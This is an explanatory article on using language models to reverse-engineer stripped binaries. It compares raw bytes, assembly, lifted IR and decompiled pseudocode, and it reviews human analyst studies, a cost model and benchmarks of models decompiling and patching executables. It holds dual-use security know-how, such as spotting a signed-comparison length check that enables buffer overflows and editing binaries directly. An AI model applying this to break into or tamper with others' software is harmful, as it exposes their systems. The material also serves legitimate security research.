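# Reverse-engineering closed-source binaries with AI: reading assembly directly, lifting it, or decompiling it

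## What a binary contains and the four forms in which it can be read

Reverse engineering software means working out what a program does from its program file, without the source code its programmers wrote. Analysts do it to study malware, look for security flaws, and patch or port programs whose source they lack. They need to because many companies distribute software only as a *binary*, a compiled file of machine code and data that a processor can run directly. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (Abusabha and Hwang, 2026) traces attempts to automate part of this work back to the 1960s, when Maurice Halstead worked on an early decompiler, a program that turns machine code into source-like text. The paper dates the first modern decompilers based on neural networks to 2018.

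Reverse engineers have since begun to use general-purpose language models as well. A *language model* is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict how a text continues. Given some code and a question, it can write an answer or more code. A binary can be given to such a model in four forms: raw bytes, assembly, an intermediate representation, or C-like pseudocode. Software tools produce each form after the first from the one before it. It is not obvious whether this translation helps or hinders the model.

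### From source code to machine code

A very small function in the programming language C is enough to show what compiling does:

```c
/* Accept only messages that fit in the buffer. */
int fits(int n) {
    return n <= 64;
}
```

The function takes an integer n and returns 1 when n is at most 64, and 0 otherwise. `int` declares a signed integer, which can be negative and occupies 32 bits on ordinary computers. A second version, identical except that it declares `unsigned int n`, would treat the same 32 bits as a number between 0 and 4,294,967,295.

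A compiler, usually GCC or Clang for C, turns this text into machine code in stages. In Abusabha and Hwang's outline, it checks the source, translates it into an *intermediate representation* (IR), rewrites the IR to make the program faster or smaller, and then generates instructions for a particular processor. An IR is a processor-independent notation for programs. Trail of Bits' *Breaking Down Binary Ninja’s Low Level IL* (2017) describes the compiler's IR as a single standard language in which the compiler can analyse and optimise the code. A linker then joins the machine code to other compiled pieces and writes one executable file.

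Compilation removes most of what made the source readable. The compiler first discards the comment, which was the only statement of what the function is for. The name `n` is also lost, because a processor has no variables, only registers (a small set of storage slots inside the chip) and memory addresses. Loops and if-statements become comparisons and jumps. Even the boundaries between functions can disappear, because the code part of a binary is one long run of bytes.

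Every operation the processor performs survives, because the program could not run without it. So do constants such as the 64 and the text of any messages the program prints. The names of functions the program imports from shared libraries usually survive too, because the operating system looks them up by name when it loads the program. A developer's own build may also contain debugging information that links each instruction to a line of source, but companies seldom ship that to customers.

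Types are partly preserved in a binary. Nothing in memory labels a value as signed or unsigned, but the processor has different instructions for acting on signed and unsigned comparisons, so the compiler's choice of instruction reveals the type wherever it affects behaviour. If the function had tested `n == 64`, the signed and unsigned versions would have compiled to identical code, because equality does not depend on sign, and that code would not show which type the programmer had declared.

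No tool or model can recover the exact original source, either. An optimising compiler would produce the same instructions for `n < 65` and `!(n > 64)`, so the most they can recover is source that behaves the same way.

### One function in four forms

With its usual optimisations on, GCC compiles the signed version to nine bytes for x86-64, the instruction set of most desktop and server processors. These raw bytes are the first form. By convention people write them in hexadecimal, two digits to a byte:

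```
31 c0 83 ff 40 0f 9e c0 c3
```

Almost any file viewer can show this much. Sourceware's *objdump*, a free command-line tool from the GNU project, does it with the option `-s`. With `-d` it prints the second form, assembly, which gives each machine instruction a short name (a mnemonic) followed by the registers or constants it works on. Leaving out the addresses, and with Intel's style of notation selected, the result is:

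```
31 c0       xor    eax, eax
83 ff 40    cmp    edi, 0x40
0f 9e c0    setle  al
c3          ret
```

By convention, a function receives its first argument in the register `rdi` and returns its result in `rax`, according to the University of Washington's *x86-64 Programming III* (2025); `edi` and `eax` are their lower halves. The `xor` sets the result to zero. The `cmp` subtracts 64 (40 in hexadecimal) from n and keeps only a few one-bit *flags* describing the difference. Then `setle`, "set if less or equal", reads the flags and writes 1 or 0 into the lowest byte of the result. The `ret` returns to the caller.

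For unsigned n, the compiler emits `setbe` ("set if below or equal") instead of `setle` and changes nothing else. c9x.me's *x86 Instruction Set Reference* lists the opcode of `setbe` as 0F 96 and that of `setle` as 0F 9E, so the two functions differ in one bit out of 72.

That bit matters a good deal. Intel's developer manual keeps the words "greater" and "less" for signed comparisons and "above" and "below" for unsigned ones, and defines each condition as a formula over the flags:

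- `setle` writes 1 when (SF XOR OF) OR ZF equals 1.
- `setbe` writes 1 when CF OR ZF equals 1.

SF, the sign flag, is the top bit of the difference. ZF is 1 when the difference is zero. CF is 1 when the subtraction, done on unsigned numbers, had to borrow, and OF is 1 when the signed difference does not fit in 32 bits. Working through five inputs gives:

| n as signed | n as unsigned | SF | OF | ZF | CF | `setle` | `setbe` |
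|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 64 | 64 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 4,294,967,295 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| −2,147,483,648 | 2,147,483,648 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The signed function accepts −1 and the unsigned function rejects it, although both receive the same 32 bits in the register, all of them ones. The two functions agree on every value from 0 to 2,147,483,647 and disagree on the other half of all possible inputs, so testing them only on small positive numbers would not reveal the difference.

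Assembly follows the bytes closely, but producing it takes some interpretation. Some of the choices are cosmetic. The code 0F 9E has a second mnemonic, `setng` ("not greater"), and a disassembler, the kind of tool that turns bytes into assembly, has to print one or the other. In the other common notation, AT&T syntax, the compare becomes `cmpl $0x40,%edi`, with the operands reversed. Choosing where to start decoding matters more, because x86 instructions vary in length. A disassembler that started one byte late, inside the `cmp`, would print `inc DWORD PTR [rax+0xf]` and then `sahf`, two valid instructions that the program never executes. According to Sourceware's manual, `-d` decodes only the parts of a file that should contain instructions, and it assumes that any symbols there (names attached to addresses) mark the start of an instruction. A file without symbols gives the disassembler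 fewer known starting points.

The text of an instruction also omits much of what the instruction does. According to Intel's table, `cmp` changes six flags, but none of them appear in `cmp edi, 0x40`, so the reader has to know about them already. An IR, the third form, makes such effects explicit. Tools produce it from a binary by *lifting*, which means translating machine instructions into the operations of a smaller and more regular language.

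Three reverse-engineering packages come up again and again in this field, and each has its own IR. Ghidra is free and comes from the US National Security Agency. Ghidra's *P-Code Reference Manual* defines its IR, P-code, as a register transfer language for reverse engineering, meaning that a program becomes a series of explicit operations on registers and memory. IDA Pro, a commercial product of the company Hex-Rays, has a decompiler that works on an IR named microcode. The third package, also commercial, is Binary Ninja, from the company Vector 35. Binary Ninja's documentation describes a family of IRs at rising levels of abstraction. In the style of its low-level language, slightly tidied, the function looks like this:

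```
eax = 0
al = edi s<= 0x40
return
```

Here `s<=` is a signed comparison, and the unsigned version would be `u<=`. Binary Ninja's internal names for the two are `LLIL_CMP_SLE` and `LLIL_CMP_ULE`, and Ghidra's are `INT_SLESSEQUAL` and `INT_LESSEQUAL`. The flags don't appear because the tool has merged the compare and the set into one operation. A more literal lifting would compute each flag on its own line. The IR can therefore be shorter than the assembly or much longer. In an example from Binary Ninja's documentation, a single conditional-move instruction, `cmove`, becomes a test, an assignment and a jump.

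An IR lifted from a binary is the same kind of notation as the IR inside a compiler, and some tools use the same one for both. But the compiler's IR comes from source code and can carry the programmer's types, while a lifted IR comes from machine code, after compilation has discarded information.

The fourth form is pseudocode. A decompiler takes the lifted IR, infers variables, types and control structures from it, and prints the result in the style of C:

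```c
bool sub_1130(int arg1)
{
    return arg1 <= 64;
}
```

IDA Pro, Ghidra and Binary Ninja all produce text like this, with small differences of style. `sub_1130` is a placeholder that the tool builds from the function's address, and `arg1` is also a placeholder. Otherwise the pseudocode is close to the source and much easier to read than nine bytes of hexadecimal. Assembly shows whether the numbers are signed in the name of an instruction, and the IR shows it in the operator. But C uses the same `<=` for signed and unsigned numbers, so the reader has to rely on whether the declaration is `int` or `unsigned int`. The decompiler infers that declaration. If the inference is wrong, and no conversion elsewhere in the line corrects it, the pseudocode describes the other function, with signed and unsigned swapped.

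The boundary between the third and fourth forms is not sharp. Binary Ninja's documentation describes the highest level of its IR as the tool's decompiler output. *Does Representation Matter?*, by Pelayo-Benedet, Borgolte and Rodríguez, gave language models either assembly or one of Binary Ninja's three main IR levels, the highest of which is effectively pseudocode.

### What changes in a commercial program

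The nine bytes above are an easy case because they are a single isolated function whose beginning and end are known. Commercial binaries differ in four ways that affect every form.

Compiler optimisation rewrites a program to run faster or take less space while giving the same results. With optimisation off, GCC would typically compile the example to eight instructions instead of four, copying n into memory and reading it straight back. This code is longer but easier to match to the source, which also treats n as a variable. Higher settings also change the code's structure, for example by loop unrolling, which writes out several rounds of a loop in a row to reduce the number of jumps. Pelayo-Benedet and colleagues point out that real-world software typically uses these higher settings, but they compiled their own test functions with optimisation off to preserve the structure of the source,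 so their results may not apply to real-world software.

Inlining blurs the boundaries between functions more than any other optimisation. The compiler copies a function's body into the calling function and drops the call. If some other function contained `if (fits(n))`, an inlining compiler would put the `cmp` there and follow it with a conditional jump, such as `jg` for signed numbers or `ja` for unsigned. No `setle` would remain, and possibly no separate `fits` either. If the caller always passed the constant 10, the compiler could remove the test. So the rule that every operation survives applies only to the operations the processor performs, which may not include everything the programmer wrote.

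Static linking copies library code into the program file, whereas a dynamically linked program loads that code from a shared file at run time. An analyst reading a statically linked binary may therefore find that much of its code is standard routines, mixed in with the code that makes the program distinctive.

Symbol stripping removes the function and variable names that a compiler and linker would otherwise leave in the file, without changing how the program runs. In an unstripped binary, the disassembly of the example would have `fits` as a heading, which is a large hint, whereas in a *stripped binary* it would have only an address.

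### The question, and three goals that can pull apart

A language model processes text as *tokens*, short fragments that are often a word or part of one. Its *context window* is the largest number of tokens it can process at once. A big program can contain millions of instructions, so it matters how long each form is and which parts the model is shown. An *agent* is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and using their output. It can fetch one function at a time and switch between forms as it works.

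*Direct reading* means the model answers from bytes or assembly, without being given a lifted or decompiled version. The question is whether direct reading does better or worse than working from an IR or pseudocode, given the same binary, model and goal.

All the other forms derive from the bytes, so in principle a model that reads the bytes has all the evidence that the translated versions are based on. A translation tool can add general knowledge. For instance, Abusabha and Hwang mention that the Hex-Rays decompiler recognises known library functions. Mostly, such a tool works out the flags, follows values from register to register and rebuilds the loops, which the model would otherwise have to do itself. But mistakes in the translation look to the model like facts about the program, and a model that sees only the pseudocode cannot check for them.

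Whether that trade is worthwhile may depend on the goal, and people often confuse three goals. The first is understanding behaviour. An analyst mapping an unfamiliar program can describe either version of the example well enough as "returns 1 if the input is no more than 64", and can see this quickly from pseudocode.

To find a flaw in this function, a reader needs one correct detail, that the comparison is signed, but doesn't need good variable names or code that compiles. According to the lost comment, the function guards a buffer, a fixed area of memory. If the caller then copies n bytes into that buffer, the signed version accepts −1, and copying code that treats its length as unsigned interprets −1 as an enormous number. A description that doesn't mention the signed comparison is useless for finding this flaw, however well it reads. The assembly shows the comparison is signed to anyone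 who knows what `setle` means.

Rebuilding source is the most demanding of the three, because all of the code must compile and then behave like the original. Researchers call the second requirement *functional correctness* and usually judge it by running tests. Compiling alone is weak evidence of correctness, since both versions of the example compile. Tests can also miss errors. A reconstruction with the wrong type would pass tests on 10, 64 and 100, and only an input such as −1 would expose the mistake.

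Even within the last goal, the best form can vary. Pelayo-Benedet and colleagues found that the best level of abstraction depended on the model's size and on whether the priority was code that compiles or code that behaves correctly.

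## How analysts work through a binary and why it takes so long

Human analysts also have to choose between assembly and pseudocode, and three studies have examined how they work. Bryant (2012), in *Understanding How Reverse Engineers Make Sense of Programs from Assembly Language Representations*, interviewed five experts and then watched four less experienced engineers work on one small program. Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2019), in *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers’ Processes*, asked 16 experienced practitioners to repeat one of their recent jobs while sharing their screens. Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues (2022), in *RE-Mind*, recorded 72 people, from students to members of top competition teams, as they read two small programs. Their findings on how analysts work are fairly consistent, but the studies provide much less evidence on how long a large commercial program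 takes.

### From a first look to a tested answer

Radey, West and Fawaz (2026) point out in *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* that no single procedure works for every binary. Still, the steps tend to come in the same order. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a stripped network program containing the `fits` function handles message lengths safely.

The analyst starts with triage, identifying the file format and target processor and checking whether the program is *packed*. A packed program is stored scrambled and unscrambles itself only when it runs, so the analyst has to unpack it before the rest is readable.

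Analysts next survey the binary's strings (stored text, such as error messages) and imported library functions. Both usually survive compilation, so they serve as a rough table of contents. In this program, the text "message too long" would be a useful find. Fifteen of the 16 participants in Votipka and colleagues' study listed strings and library calls at this stage, and seven also ran the program to see what it did in ordinary use.

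The analyst then has to find the functions that matter. A disassembler can list every place in the code that uses a given string, so the analyst can trace "message too long" to the function that prints it, and from there to the function that calls it. At this point people scan more than they read, looking for *beacons*, recognisable patterns that suggest what the code does. One participant was examining code from a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and saw the names of several well-known websites, followed by calls that open connections. He concluded that the program was checking whether it was online. When nothing stands out, some analysts start with the largest function. Analysts can easily go wrong at this stage. One of the engineers Bryant watched spent most of the session on a routine that processed file names, apparently without noticing that the debugger had moved out of the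 program and into a Windows library.

Recovering control flow means working out which conditions lead to which code. Tools help by drawing a function as a graph of *basic blocks*, stretches of instructions that always run from start to finish. A participant in Votipka and colleagues' study wanted to know whether a program could read a piece of memory before anything had been written there. He traced four paths through the function that should have filled it. Two wrote to the memory and two made the program exit before the read, so the program could not read the memory before it was written.

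Constants often help an analyst recognise an algorithm. Another participant, reading a short function in a card game, saw it count from 0 to 51, decided the numbers represented a deck of cards, and stopped reading. A third suspected that some malware used Blowfish encryption, so he downloaded a public version and compared the two programs' output on a file of zeros.

Some questions need more precision than that, because the analyst has to work out the exact conditions an input must meet to produce a particular behaviour. In the example, n must be at most 64 *as a signed number*, so −1 passes.

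That is only a hypothesis until the analyst tests it, usually in a debugger, which pauses a running program and shows its registers and memory. Here the analyst would pause at the comparison with n set to −1 and see which way the program went. Thirteen of the 16 participants tested their ideas by running code under chosen conditions. Running the code isn't always practical. One participant, who was studying software from a cheap camera, worked only from the disassembly because setting up a simulated camera would have taken too long. Test results usually raise new questions, and the analyst goes back to scanning.

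### When people switch between assembly and pseudocode

The experts Bryant interviewed in 2011 worked mainly from assembly. They avoided decompilers or checked the output before trusting it, and they translated instructions into pseudocode themselves, in their heads, on paper or in a text editor. Once they understood a long sequence of instructions, they labeled it, for example as a "decryption routine", and no longer had to think about its details. Bryant saw little of this translation when observing four engineers, who had a year and a half of reverse-engineering experience on average. Writing pseudocode for the main function was the seventh of eight steps in their task, and only one of them had begun it when time ran out.

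Decompilers were ordinary tools by the time Votipka and colleagues held their sessions in 2018 and early 2019, and nine of the 16 participants used one. One participant spent most of his time in the Hex-Rays decompiler because, although he admitted it makes mistakes, he said it is "only wrong in specific ways". If he saw what looked like an infinite loop, he suspected the decompiler, since programmers rarely write anything that odd. Five participants said they weighed readability against accuracy like this and switched to another view to check when something looked wrong. Nine read code line by line at some point, but the researchers never saw anyone read more than 50 lines that way.

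These counts are rough and probably understate the false leads, because they record what people happened to mention or do while repeating a job they had already solved. The shift towards decompilers may reflect better tools or just different people, since Bryant's experts all came from US government work or its contractors. Still, it is clear enough that the later group usually read pseudocode for speed and turned to assembly when the pseudocode looked doubtful.

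Mantovani and colleagues gave participants only the assembly, with no decompiler or debugger, for two stripped programs compiled from 146 and 207 lines of C. The screen blurred every basic block except the one under the mouse, so the researchers could time how long participants looked at each one. Over 272 hours of recordings, experts took an average of 92 minutes to solve both exercises, and novices took an average of 340.

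That comparison is partly circular, because the researchers used a cut-off of 172 minutes to decide who counted as an expert. A fairer one groups people by their earlier answers about how often they did this work. Those who answered "often" averaged 86 minutes, those who answered "sometimes" 233, and those who answered "never" 301. So practice seems to make a large difference.

Much of the experts' advantage came from skipping code or dismissing it quickly. The two programs had 155 basic blocks, of which 94 were on the path to the solution. The median expert never looked at 24 of the blocks, while the median novice skipped only six. Experts also dismissed about 22% of blocks after a single look of under two seconds, compared with 7% for novices. A block's length only weakly predicted how long people spent on it. Many of the blocks that slowed novices in particular were just a few instructions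 long, and some contained less common instructions such as `setnz`, a relative of `setle`. A shorter form of the same code is therefore not necessarily quicker for a person to understand.

Rebuilding source code takes a different kind of effort. In *Decomperson*, Burk, Pagani and colleagues (2022) ran a 24-hour contest in which over 150 people tried to write source code that compiled to exactly the same instructions as a given binary. They made more than 35,000 submissions and got over 300 exact matches. People can evidently do this, but the contest made it easier. The binaries were not stripped, and the system compiled every submission with the right compiler and settings, then highlighted the remaining differences.

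### The speed bump

A skilled person with enough time can read the instructions in a compiled program, after unpacking it if it is packed. Compilation still creates a *speed bump*, which is the extra time and effort needed to answer a question about a program from its binary when the source is not available. It has four parts.

One reason the work takes so long is that few people have the skills for it. *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lists binary formats, instruction sets, compiler optimisations, operating-system internals and anti-analysis tricks among the things an analyst needs to know. Mantovani and colleagues argue that there are too few experts to meet the world's security needs, though they give no count.

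Each target also takes hours of work. The jobs that participants demonstrated to Votipka and colleagues had originally taken from several hours to weeks. In an earlier experiment cited in the same paper, people needed 39 minutes on average to answer common malware questions about decompiled snippets of under 150 lines. Some of the time goes on bookkeeping. Fourteen of the 16 participants in Votipka's study had to transfer information manually between the tools that show code and the tools that run it, and the engineers interviewed for *Exploring Provenance Needs in Software Reverse Engineering* (2020) had trouble keeping track of their hypotheses and organising their results. Bryant's experts cared more about finishing quickly than about understanding a program in detail, and they weighed the extra hours against their value to whoever was paying.

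Program size adds to this. At 39 minutes per 150 lines, a program of 150,000 lines would take 650 hours, or about 16 working weeks. Analysts don't read the whole program, and Bryant's experts said they commonly ignored large parts of one. Size therefore mostly makes it harder to find the right place to look, and more likely that analysts never open the important function.

The last part is the risk of a wrong answer. An analyst who overlooks the signed comparison in `fits` will report that a flawed program is safe, and nothing in the report will look wrong. Bryant's experts also described malicious programs that mislead the analyst. When a search finds no flaws, the program may have none, or the analyst may have missed them.

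### When reading a binary is worth the cost

A simple model puts these parts together. Reading pays when

V > C / p

where V is the value of a correct answer, C is the cost of one attempt, and p is the chance that an attempt succeeds. If p is one half, it takes two attempts on average to get an answer, so the answer costs 2C. Skill and hours mostly affect C, while size affects both C and p.

The formula assumes that failures are obvious and do no harm. If there is a chance q that someone believes a wrong answer and loses an amount L as a result, the condition becomes

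V > (C + qL) / p

Take a small company that depends on the network program in the example, whose maker has gone out of business. Assume that a correct answer about the length check is worth $15,000 to the company, and that it can hire either of two analysts:

| | Experienced analyst | Less experienced analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly rate (assumed) | $120 | $60 |
| Hours | 40 (assumed) | 108 |
| Cost per attempt, C | $4,800 | $6,480 |
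| Chance of success, p (assumed) | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| C / p | $8,000 | $21,600 |

The 108 hours come from multiplying 40 hours by 2.7, the ratio between the "sometimes" and "often" groups in Mantovani and colleagues' experiment. The success rates are guesses. For comparison, 72 of the 95 people (76%) who responded to that study's invitation solved both exercises, but the exercises were tiny. With these figures, the experienced analyst is worth hiring and the other is not, despite charging half as much per hour.

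Wrong answers narrow the margin. If the experienced analyst has a 10% chance of wrongly calling the program safe, and that mistake would cost the company $30,000, the threshold rises from $8,000 to $13,000.

If the answer were worth only $5,000, the company would not hire either analyst, even though the experienced one could probably find it. Withholding source code protects a program by making analysis too expensive for its expected return, and this protection weakens if C falls or p rises. AI could change both, and researchers have since run a trial comparing analysts with and without AI help.

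### Which steps are mechanical

How much effort automation saves depends on which steps it takes over. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) draws on the human studies to divide the work into eight stages for scoring AI agents. It found that agents mostly stall at the stages that need comprehension. Four stages are classed as actions: triage, disassembling or decompiling the program, building a script or other tool that produces the required input, and submitting a correct answer. The other four need insight: understanding the control flow, recognising the algorithm, naming it, and extracting the conditions.

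This division is based on what a scoring program can verify, so it does not quite match where analysts have to think. A tool lists a program's strings in seconds, but the analyst still has to pick out the few that matter. Most of Votipka and colleagues' participants relied on experience to decide where to look. Running a program is also mechanical, but designing a run that would settle a question takes judgment. Radey and colleagues note that people still do much of the work of analysing running programs.

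In the cost model, speeding up comprehension can save more than automating mechanical work. If 8 of the experienced analyst's 40 hours are mechanical, automating them completely at no cost would lower C / p from $8,000 to $6,400. Halving the 32 hours of comprehension would lower it to $4,800, or to $3,600 if better understanding also raised the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.8.

Bryant's experts came to understand the code partly by translating the assembly into pseudocode by hand. A decompiler automates this translation, but the analyst still has to notice where it has gone wrong.

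## Reading bytes and assembly directly

A language model given only a function's assembly may write a few lines of C-like code in its reasoning before it answers, much as Bryant's experts translated assembly by hand. This still counts as direct reading, even though the model then works partly from something like pseudocode, because direct reading depends only on what the model receives.

A model without a decompiler may still form a higher-level description of the code. Even if it writes no notes, it may represent `fits` internally as "n is at most 64". It would be surprising if it didn't, because understanding a function takes more than having a list of its instructions in mind. The prompt and tools show whether the model had a decompiler, but it is much harder to tell whether it formed such a description. Experiments on direct reading can therefore show whether a model needs a decompiler's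 output, but not whether it does something like decompiling on its own.

Direct reading can start from assembly or from bytes. Bytes are much harder because the model must also decode them into instructions, a step that a disassembler has already done for assembly.

### What the model has to work out

A model that starts from bytes has to decode them into instructions. x86 instructions range from one to 15 bytes, so getting one length wrong can make the model misread the instructions that follow. Most processors also store numbers that take more than one byte with the lowest byte first, so 1,000, which is 3e8 in hexadecimal, appears in the file as `e8 03 00 00`.

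Assembly removes that step, but the model still has to track what each register holds. `rax` may hold a length on one line and a memory address three lines later. The model also has to track the flags, because a jump may depend on a comparison several lines earlier, provided that nothing in between has changed the flags.

Functions also keep values on the *stack*, an area of memory for temporary data. With optimisation off, GCC compiles the test in `fits` to something like this:

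```
mov  DWORD PTR [rbp-4], edi
cmp  DWORD PTR [rbp-4], 64
```

The model has to track that the slot `[rbp-4]` now holds n, and a long function can have dozens of these unnamed slots. In *Nova* (2025), Jiang, Wang and colleagues give an example in which a one-line comparison of two integers takes five instructions, none of which reveals much on its own about what the line does.

Function calls are also difficult because an instruction such as `call sub_1130` doesn't list the arguments. The model has to find the last value written to `edi` before the call and account for the registers that the called function may overwrite. The rules also vary by system. For example, 64-bit Windows programs pass the first argument in `rcx` instead of `rdi`.

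Compilers also replace slow operations with faster ones that look unrelated. Division is the best-known example. On Intel's Skylake processors, a 64-bit unsigned division takes 35 clock cycles and a multiplication takes three, according to Ertl, in *Integer Division by Multiplying with the Double-Width Reciprocal*. So when a program divides an unsigned integer by ten, GCC produces code like this, from *Division without using div or idiv instructions* (2021):

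```
mov   r8d, 3435973837
mov   eax, esi
imul  rax, r8
shr   rax, 35
```

The code divides a number n, which arrives in `esi`, by ten. It multiplies n by 3,435,973,837 and shifts the product right by 35 bits, which divides the product by 2³⁵ and drops the fraction. The assembly therefore contains no division instruction and no constant 10.

The constant comes from 2³⁵ / 10, which is 3,435,973,836.8. The compiler rounds this up to a whole number m, so that 10m = 2³⁵ + 2. It follows that

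n × m / 2³⁵ = n / 10 + n / (5 × 2³⁵)

The last term is the rounding error, which is always less than 1/40 because n is less than 2³². The fractional part of n / 10 is at most 0.9, so the error can't push the result up to the next whole number, and dropping the fraction gives the exact answer for every 32-bit n. For n = 123, the product is 422,624,781,951. Dividing by 2³⁵, or 34,359,738,368, gives slightly more than 12.3, and the shift leaves 12.

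The division is unsigned even though it uses `imul`, the signed multiplication instruction. This works because the lowest 64 bits of the product are the same for signed and unsigned multiplication. The `shr` instruction then treats the product as unsigned by filling the empty high bits with zeros. `sar` would copy the sign bit instead and give wrong answers for n above about 2.68 billion.

A reader who recognizes the constant can skip all of this. It is `cccccccd` in hexadecimal, which is easy to remember, and it appears in ordinary code. *Multiplying our way out of division* shows it in a routine that converts a number to decimal digits. Decompilers usually have a rule that turns the pattern back into `n / 10`.

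### Whether assembly is enough

The main argument for direct reading is that all the other forms derive from the bytes. Information theory has a theorem that makes this precise, the *data-processing inequality*. Let S be whatever someone wants to know about a program, B the binary, and P the pseudocode. If P depends only on B, then

I(S; P) ≤ I(S; B)

Here I(S; B) is the *mutual information* between S and B, which measures how much knowing B reduces uncertainty about S. Processing can lose information about the program but can't add any.

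If the decompiler also uses outside knowledge K, such as its patterns for library functions, the limit becomes I(S; B, K), and the pseudocode may then include routine names that were stripped from the binary. But a model trained on a lot of public code may already contain much of K.

Pseudocode can also leave out something the model needs. *LLM-assisted Generation of Pseudo-C2 Servers for IoT Malware Dynamic Analysis* (2026) describes a system that builds imitations of the servers that send commands to malware. A model had to work out from the malware how the two communicate. The tool that connected the model to Ghidra could fetch decompiled code but not the raw bytes at a given address, so some attempts failed. The researchers then added access to the bytes.

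The objection to this argument is that the inequality measures information but not the work needed to extract it. A zip file contains all the information in its documents, but nobody can read them without unpacking it. A decompiler does the equivalent work on a binary reliably, while a model reading the binary directly may make a mistake at any step. Suppose that understanding a function takes 200 steps and the model gets each one right 99.5% of the time, independently of the others. It gets all 200 right only 37% of the time. At 99.95% per step, it does so 90% of the time. A modest improvement in per-step reliability could therefore turn a model that usually fails at direct reading into one that usually succeeds.

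Pseudocode also looks more like the text that models have learned from. *REx86* (Lea, Ghawaly and colleagues, 2025) used cross-entropy loss, where lower is better, to measure how well eight open models predicted reference answers to tasks about x86 assembly. Seven models started between 1.5 and 2.3. CodeGemma-7B started at 5.4, which suggested to the researchers that it had seen very little x86 assembly. After training on about 4,200 examples, all eight scored below 0.7, although some of that drop may only reflect learning the answer format.

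Jiang and colleagues add that compiler optimisation gives the same function several very different forms in assembly, so a model has to learn more patterns for the same behaviour. These difficulties don't contradict the inequality, because assembly can be sufficient in principle and still be a poor choice for a particular model. Only experiments can show which models it is a poor choice for.

### Early scores and models trained on assembly

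General-purpose models did badly on assembly in the first large tests. *BinMetric*, a 2025 benchmark by Shang, Chen and colleagues, tested 12 models on 1,000 questions drawn mostly from 20 open-source C projects. A June 2023 version of GPT-4 did best overall.

In one task, GPT-4 had to reconstruct a function call from assembly, with a sensible name and arguments. It scored 9.6% on a measure of overlap with the original text, barely more than the 8.5% of IDA Pro's decompiler. In another task, it had to write the C source of a whole function, and it scored 26% for similarity to the original, against 18.6% for IDA Pro. Shang and colleagues describe the input for this second task as assembly, although they call it pseudocode in one passage. A correct answer with different names scores low on both measures, and the binaries no longer contained the original names, so some of the low scores were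 unavoidable.

That excuse doesn't apply to writing x86 assembly from a description, because the researchers ran the generated programs against tests. The models passed in less than 1% of cases on average, and the best model passed in 4%. Only 11% of GPT-4's programs had valid enough syntax to build.

Given pseudocode, GPT-4 named the type of algorithm 84% of the time. Picking a category from a list is also a much easier question, so this score alone doesn't show that pseudocode is the better form of input. A fair test would use the same question and the same functions for each form.

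Jiang and colleagues built Nova, a model for assembly, by further training the source-code model DeepSeek-Coder on about 4.3 million x86-64 functions compiled at four optimisation levels. In an ordinary language model, each token can draw on every token before it. Nova adds a marker at the end of each instruction to summarise it, and in half of the network's attention heads (the parts that relate tokens to one another) only these markers link distant instructions. The training also makes the model's internal representations of the same function more similar across optimisation levels.

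The researchers tested Nova on the assembly of 164 small C functions, each compiled at all four optimisation levels, and ran the C code it wrote. On average, 34.4% of attempts by the larger version of Nova passed every test, compared with 16.8% for GPT-4o, a far larger general model. Nova's score fell from 48.8% on unoptimised code to 27.2% at the highest optimisation level.

Ordinary further training on assembly alone brought a smaller, 1.3-billion-parameter version of Nova to 15.8%, close to GPT-4o. The new training method raised this to 21.9%, and adding the markers raised it to 25.2%. Much of GPT-4o's weakness may therefore have come from too little training on assembly, which supports the objection about training data.

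*ASAP* (2026) lists several other models trained to turn assembly into source code. Two other projects aim more at explanation. *ASMA-Tune* (2025) connects an assembly encoder to a language model that writes about the code, and *C-ing Clearly* (2025) uses matching C code to teach models to explain assembly.

Lea and colleagues' REx86 also explains code, by adding comments to x86 assembly. It is a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder with extra training, and it runs on a single gaming graphics card, so analysts can use it on networks with no internet connection. The researchers gave cybersecurity students three hours to work out the purpose of a piece of mock malware. Among students who had REx86's comments and could chat with the model, 53% succeeded, compared with 31% of those who had the same help from the original model and 33% of those with no AI help. The analysis covered only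 43 students, and a gap of this size between the two models could easily be chance (p = 0.189). The REx86 group did report more help with understanding individual lines.

One of REx86's comments shows that a good general description can include a false detail. The code reverses the order of all 32 bits in `eax`. REx86 correctly described a series of swaps, except for the order of two of them, but added that an input of 1 gives 1,717,986,919. The correct result is 2,147,483,648, because the lowest bit moves to the top. The wrong number is 2³⁴ / 10 rounded up, a constant that compilers use for signed division by ten, so the model may have repeated a value from other assembly.

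### Editing programs written as bits

By late 2026, at least one general model could edit very small programs without seeing their assembly. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?*, gave six models executables written as ones and zeros and asked them to change what the programs did. The files were for AArch64, the 64-bit instruction set of Arm processors, and averaged 1,526 bytes, or about 13,700 characters as bits. The models answered with replacements for particular runs of bits. A script applied them and ran each edited file against five to eight hidden tests of both the new behaviour and the old behaviour that was supposed to stay the same.

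Each of the 100 tasks asked for a different value, such as a new threshold, a different decision, such as a reversed comparison, or new logic, such as a guard against division by zero. Each task came with and without a disassembler listing, and with five amounts of source information, from none to the exact source change, for a total of 6,000 runs. The models had one attempt per run, no tools, and up to 60,000 tokens of output, except Nemotron-3 Super, which its provider limited to 32,768.

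To edit a binary, a model has to find the right instruction and then encode a new one. A successful edit is therefore good evidence that the model could read the relevant code, but a model that read the code correctly may still fail at a later step.

| Model | Solved from bits only (of 500) | Solved with listing (of 500) | Mean output tokens, bits only | Mean output tokens, with listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
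| Claude Opus 5.5 | 491 (98%) | 498 (100%) | 1,363 | 1,058 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 238 (48%) | 490 (98%) | 42,985 | 7,240 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89 (18%) | 190 (38%) | 3,260 | 6,500 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69 (14%) | 112 (22%) | 20,171 | 12,952 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 47 (9%) | 142 (28%) | 54,792 | 42,575 |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 25 (5%) | 90 (18%) | 30,104 | 26,761 |

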